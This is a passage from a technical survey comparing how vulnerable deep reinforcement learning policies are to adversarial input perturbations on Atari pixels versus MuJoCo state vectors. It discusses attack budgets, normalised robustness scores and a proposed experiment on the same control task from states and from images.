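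The trend may not continue down to very small inputs. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) also found that robustness generally fell as images grew, but under all but one of its attacks, robustness was also worse for the smallest images, which the paper suggests was due to overfitting. Although small images differ from state vectors, this result is a reason to be cautious about extending the trend from thousands of input dimensions to 11.

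*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) relates vulnerability to the fraction of inputs that the attacker can change. When the fraction is small, adversarial examples are hard to find even with a large ε. The usual attacks on Hopper and Atari change every input, so the fraction is 1 for both and gives no reason to expect a difference in vulnerability. The fraction would matter for an attack on only the joint sensors of a robot that also has a camera. Seventeen joint readings beside a 64 × 64 colour image make up 0.14 per cent of the inputs, though a policy may rely on them far more than that share suggests.

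In a related result for simulated robots, *Adversarial Policies* (2019) reports that Humanoid victims were substantially more vulnerable than Ant victims, which have fewer inputs. The attacker controlled an opposing robot in a two-player game and could affect the victim only by moving that robot. No ε limited the change in the victim's input, so the result is weak evidence about false readings.

### Atari and MuJoCo losses in the same papers

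Zhang and colleagues tested attacks on both state and pixel inputs in 2020. Their Atari policies, trained with deep Q-learning (DQN), read pixels and choose from a short list of joystick actions. The attack uses ten steps of projected gradient descent to try to make the policy abandon its preferred action, and may change each pixel by at most 1/255, or one grey level in an 8-bit image. SA-DQN, the DQN counterpart of SA-PPO, penalizes the network during training when an altered image would make another action look better than the preferred one. The table shows the version that finds these images by gradient search. Each cell gives the return without an attack, then with one.

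| Game | Vanilla DQN | Adversarial training, half of frames | SA-DQN, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 → −21 | 10 → −21 | 21 → 21 |
| Freeway | 34 → 0 | 25 → 0 | 34 → 24 |
| BankHeist | 1308 → 56 | 1126 → 9 | 1245 → 1006 |

Under attack, the vanilla Atari policies lose every point in Pong, never cross the road in Freeway, and keep 4 per cent of their return in BankHeist. The vanilla PPO policies in the same paper keep 17 to 23 per cent of their return on state vectors under the strongest attack. The Atari attack tries only to change the policy's action, without targeting low-value actions. The most similar MuJoCo attack in this respect is MAD, which hardly affected the PPO policy on Walker2d.

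Sun and colleagues found that far smaller changes were enough. Their PA-AD attack reduced a DQN policy's score on Pong from 21 to −21 with a budget of 0.0002, about a twentieth of one grey level. An 8-bit image cannot store such a small change, so the attacker must change the network's input after the program converts the pixels to fractions. Of the 13 Atari tests in their main table, 12 used budgets of about half a grey level or less. These tests show how sensitive the networks are, but an attacker who could only alter the stored image would need a larger budget.

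At ε = 0.0002, the Atari frame has an εn of 1.4, above Hopper's 0.8, but an ε√n of 0.017, far below Hopper's 0.25. Even if the pixels' standard deviation were 0.2, ε√n would rise only to 0.08. The untrained-network rule therefore doesn't explain why Pong collapses at such a small budget, and something about the trained networks or the task must contribute.

Other papers also attack both kinds of policy without matching the tasks. Qiaoben and colleagues report that their attack produced the lowest returns in most of their Atari and MuJoCo environments. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) attacked PPO policies on Walker2d and Humanoid after tests on Atari, and concluded that the attacks behave similarly with discrete and continuous actions. This conclusion is about how well the different attacks work, in particular "universal" perturbations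 that an attacker computes in advance and reuses. It does not mean that the two kinds of policy lose equal shares of their return.

### Obstacles to a direct comparison

Much of the difference may come from the type of action. If a DQN policy rates two actions at 10.00 and 9.99, a tiny change in the image can switch it from one to the other. The distance between the two choices in the 2020 theorem is then 1, the largest possible, although such a switch is not always harmful. A motor command usually shifts gradually, and a small shift may leave the gait intact.

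The training algorithm matters too. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) found that Atari policies trained with TRPO or A3C, an actor-critic method, seemed more resistant than others. Sun and colleagues got similar results when they attacked DQN and A2C, a close relative of A3C, on five games. A2C lost a smaller share of its score on four of them, even though its attack budget was always larger. On Tutankham, for example, DQN's score fell from 227 to 0 at a budget of 0.00075, while A2C's fell from 258 to 71 at 0.001. The exception was Seaquest, where the budget for A2C was ten times that for DQN. Comparing DQN on pixels with PPO on states therefore mixes the effect of the input with that of the algorithm.

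Scores also have different lower limits. A Pong score cannot go below −21, so once an attack reaches −21, a stronger one cannot lower the score further. But Ant's return can fall far below zero. A loss of 100 per cent therefore means something different in each task, and on Pong a fall from 21 to −21 is a loss of 200 per cent.

An attack that works well on state vectors may work less well on pixels. SA-RL, the adversary that learns to output a change for every input, was among the strongest attacks on MuJoCo state vectors, but on Atari it barely improved on random noise, leaving DQN with 20 points on Pong and its full 34 on Freeway. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the size of the image, which kept the adversary from learning a good attack in the training steps allowed. A policy can therefore look robust because it has too many inputs for the attacker's learning method.

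### What a pixel budget can depict

The two budgets also differ in what they let the attacker misreport. A false joint angle misinforms the policy about the robot's posture, and even a sensible policy should respond to it, whereas an image with each pixel changed by one grey level still shows the original posture. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that attacks with a per-pixel or similar limit barely alter an image's meaning even when the budget is fairly large, and that this makes current defences look better than they are.

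A rough calculation puts the two budgets on the same scale. Suppose a robot's lower leg is 15 pixels long in the image and differs from the background by 0.4 in brightness. Turning the leg by 0.015 rad, the illustrative angle error used earlier, moves its tip by 0.225 pixels. If the renderer blends colours where the leg partly covers a pixel, edge pixels change by up to 0.225 × 0.4 = 0.09, or 23 grey levels. An attacker with a budget of one grey level could depict an angle error of only about 0.0007 rad.

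At 1/255, the picture still contains nearly all the information about posture, so a policy that loses its return is reacting to patterns unrelated to posture. On a state vector, part of the loss may come from such overreaction and part from wrong information. The results for defended policies are weak evidence for this account. SA-DQN keeps its full score on Pong, whereas the SA-PPO policies on Hopper still lose 60 per cent or more under the robust Sarsa attack. However, the Atari test used only the gradient attack, and even under that attack SA-DQN loses 30 per cent on Freeway.

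### Putting losses on one scale

Part of the problem is easy to solve. Each return can be expressed as a position between a lower limit, such as the return of a policy that acts at random, and the return without an attack:

share kept = (attack return − lower limit) / (normal return − lower limit)

This rescaling makes Pong scores and Hopper returns comparable, although Ant returns can still fall below zero if the lower limit is the return of a random policy.

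A single budget can also give a misleading picture, so some papers average over several. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) scales returns between a minimum and a maximum and averages them over increasing budgets. By this score, plain SAC policies reach 46.1 on Hopper and 55.7 on Walker2d, and policies that first round their input to a learned set of values reach 56.2 and 68.4. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, a benchmark for agents that control robots from images, use the area under the curve of return against ε:

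nAUC = area / (largest ε × highest possible return)

An agent that keeps the highest possible return at every budget scores 1. The second factor is fixed at 1,000 for the tasks from DeepMind's Control Suite, regardless of the agent's own normal return. An agent that normally earns 859 therefore cannot be expected to score more than about 0.86, however robust it is.

Neither score makes the budgets comparable. Extending the test to larger values of ε lowers the average even though the policy has not changed, and there is no rule for matching a range of pixel budgets to a range of standard deviations.

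The two kinds of attack can be compared by dividing the smallest ε at which random noise halves the return by the smallest ε at which the attack does. The unit of ε cancels, whether it is a grey level or a standard deviation. For a linear policy with equally important inputs, this ratio should be about √(3n), as calculated earlier, which is 6 for Hopper, 34 for Humanoid and 145 for an Atari frame. Measured ratios near these values would be good evidence that the number of inputs explains the difference. The test is limited because the program clips pixels that very strong noise pushes past black or white.

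### The same task from states and from pixels

The most useful evidence would come from attacking policies trained on the same control task, some from state inputs and others from pixels. None of the studies discussed here makes that comparison, though several come close.

The June 2026 benchmark by Zhang, Tan and colleagues is the largest of them. It covers 20 tasks, ten of them from the Control Suite, which uses MuJoCo and includes walking and hopping robots. The attacks target four agents of the Dreamer family, all of which take only images as input. A Dreamer agent turns each image into a compact internal state, learns a model of how that state changes, and trains its policy partly on imagined sequences.

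R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the pixel policies tested on the Control Suite tasks, has an nAUC of 0.82 under random noise but only 0.35 to 0.42 under the five gradient attacks. Continuous motor commands therefore do not protect pixel policies from these attacks. However, the attack budgets are large. Some tests use 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, or about 10, 20 and 31 grey levels if pixels run from 0 to 1.

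The attacks rank differently on pixel inputs than on state vectors. Lowering the critic's V was usually a weak attack against PPO on state vectors, but here it did the most damage in 32 of 80 combinations of agent and task, compared with only 12 for the attack most like MAD. One possible reason is that Dreamer agents have a memory, so a false image can distort the internal state used at later steps. The test may also understate the MAD-like attack. The procedure as printed starts from the true image, where the divergence has zero gradient, and half of the results come from a single gradient step. Random sampling inside the agent may still give that first step a direction, as noise does in MAD.

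Memory makes the comparison harder, because the standard PPO policies on state vectors have none. On four Control Suite tasks, R2-Dreamer had an nAUC of 0.44 when the V attack covered the whole episode, 0.68 when it covered only the first half, and 0.74 when it covered only the second half. Attacking every fourth image gave 0.89, so the unattacked images in between largely restored the agent's behaviour.

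*SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adapts the critic-guided attack, MAD, PA-AD and the trained adversary from state vectors to images. It tests them on policies trained for five MuJoCo tasks with DrQ-SAC, a version of SAC that learns from randomly altered copies of its images. At a budget of 8/255, the return on Cheetah Run was 1.6 under SEBA's own attack, which uses a network to generate the perturbation, and 151 under projected gradient descent. On Reacher Hard, the return was 0.3 under SEBA's attack and 593 under the trained adversary. These results again show that a method that is effective on state vectors may not be effective on images. The nearest state-vector counterpart to Cheetah Run is HalfCheetah, where robust Sarsa reduced a policy's return from 7117 to 489, but the rewards, algorithms and budgets all differ.

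Two other 2026 studies, *WMAttack* and *CIVA*, change only the agent's image inputs. *CIVA* uses the same victim set-up for a walking robot, Pong and the open-world game Crafter, with perturbations of 24/255. This helps to separate the effects of continuous and discrete actions, but the input is an image in every case.

A suitable experiment would use a task such as Walker Walk from the Control Suite, with the same physics, reward and motor commands throughout:

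1. Train policies from the state vector and from images with the same algorithm, for instance SAC, using at least ten training runs for each.
2. Give both kinds of policy the same number of past readings, and compare only policies with similar normal returns.
3. Attack each policy with random noise, MAD, robust Sarsa and PA-AD over a wide range of budgets, and keep the strongest attack at each budget.
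4. Compare the ratio of noise budget to attack budget, and also the losses at budgets that can depict the same error in posture.
5. Repeat the image tests at several resolutions, and the state tests with redundant coordinates added to the vector.

The last step would separate the effect of the number of inputs from the effect of their type. If the ratio rose with both the resolution and the number of redundant coordinates, the result would support the dimension argument. If image policies remained more fragile than state policies with a similar number of inputs, the cause would have to be something other than the number of inputs, perhaps the layers that extract the posture from the image. To check this, an experimenter could train a network to estimate the state vector from the image, pass its estimate to a frozen state policy, and measure how large an error in each joint angle a given change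 in the pixels produces.
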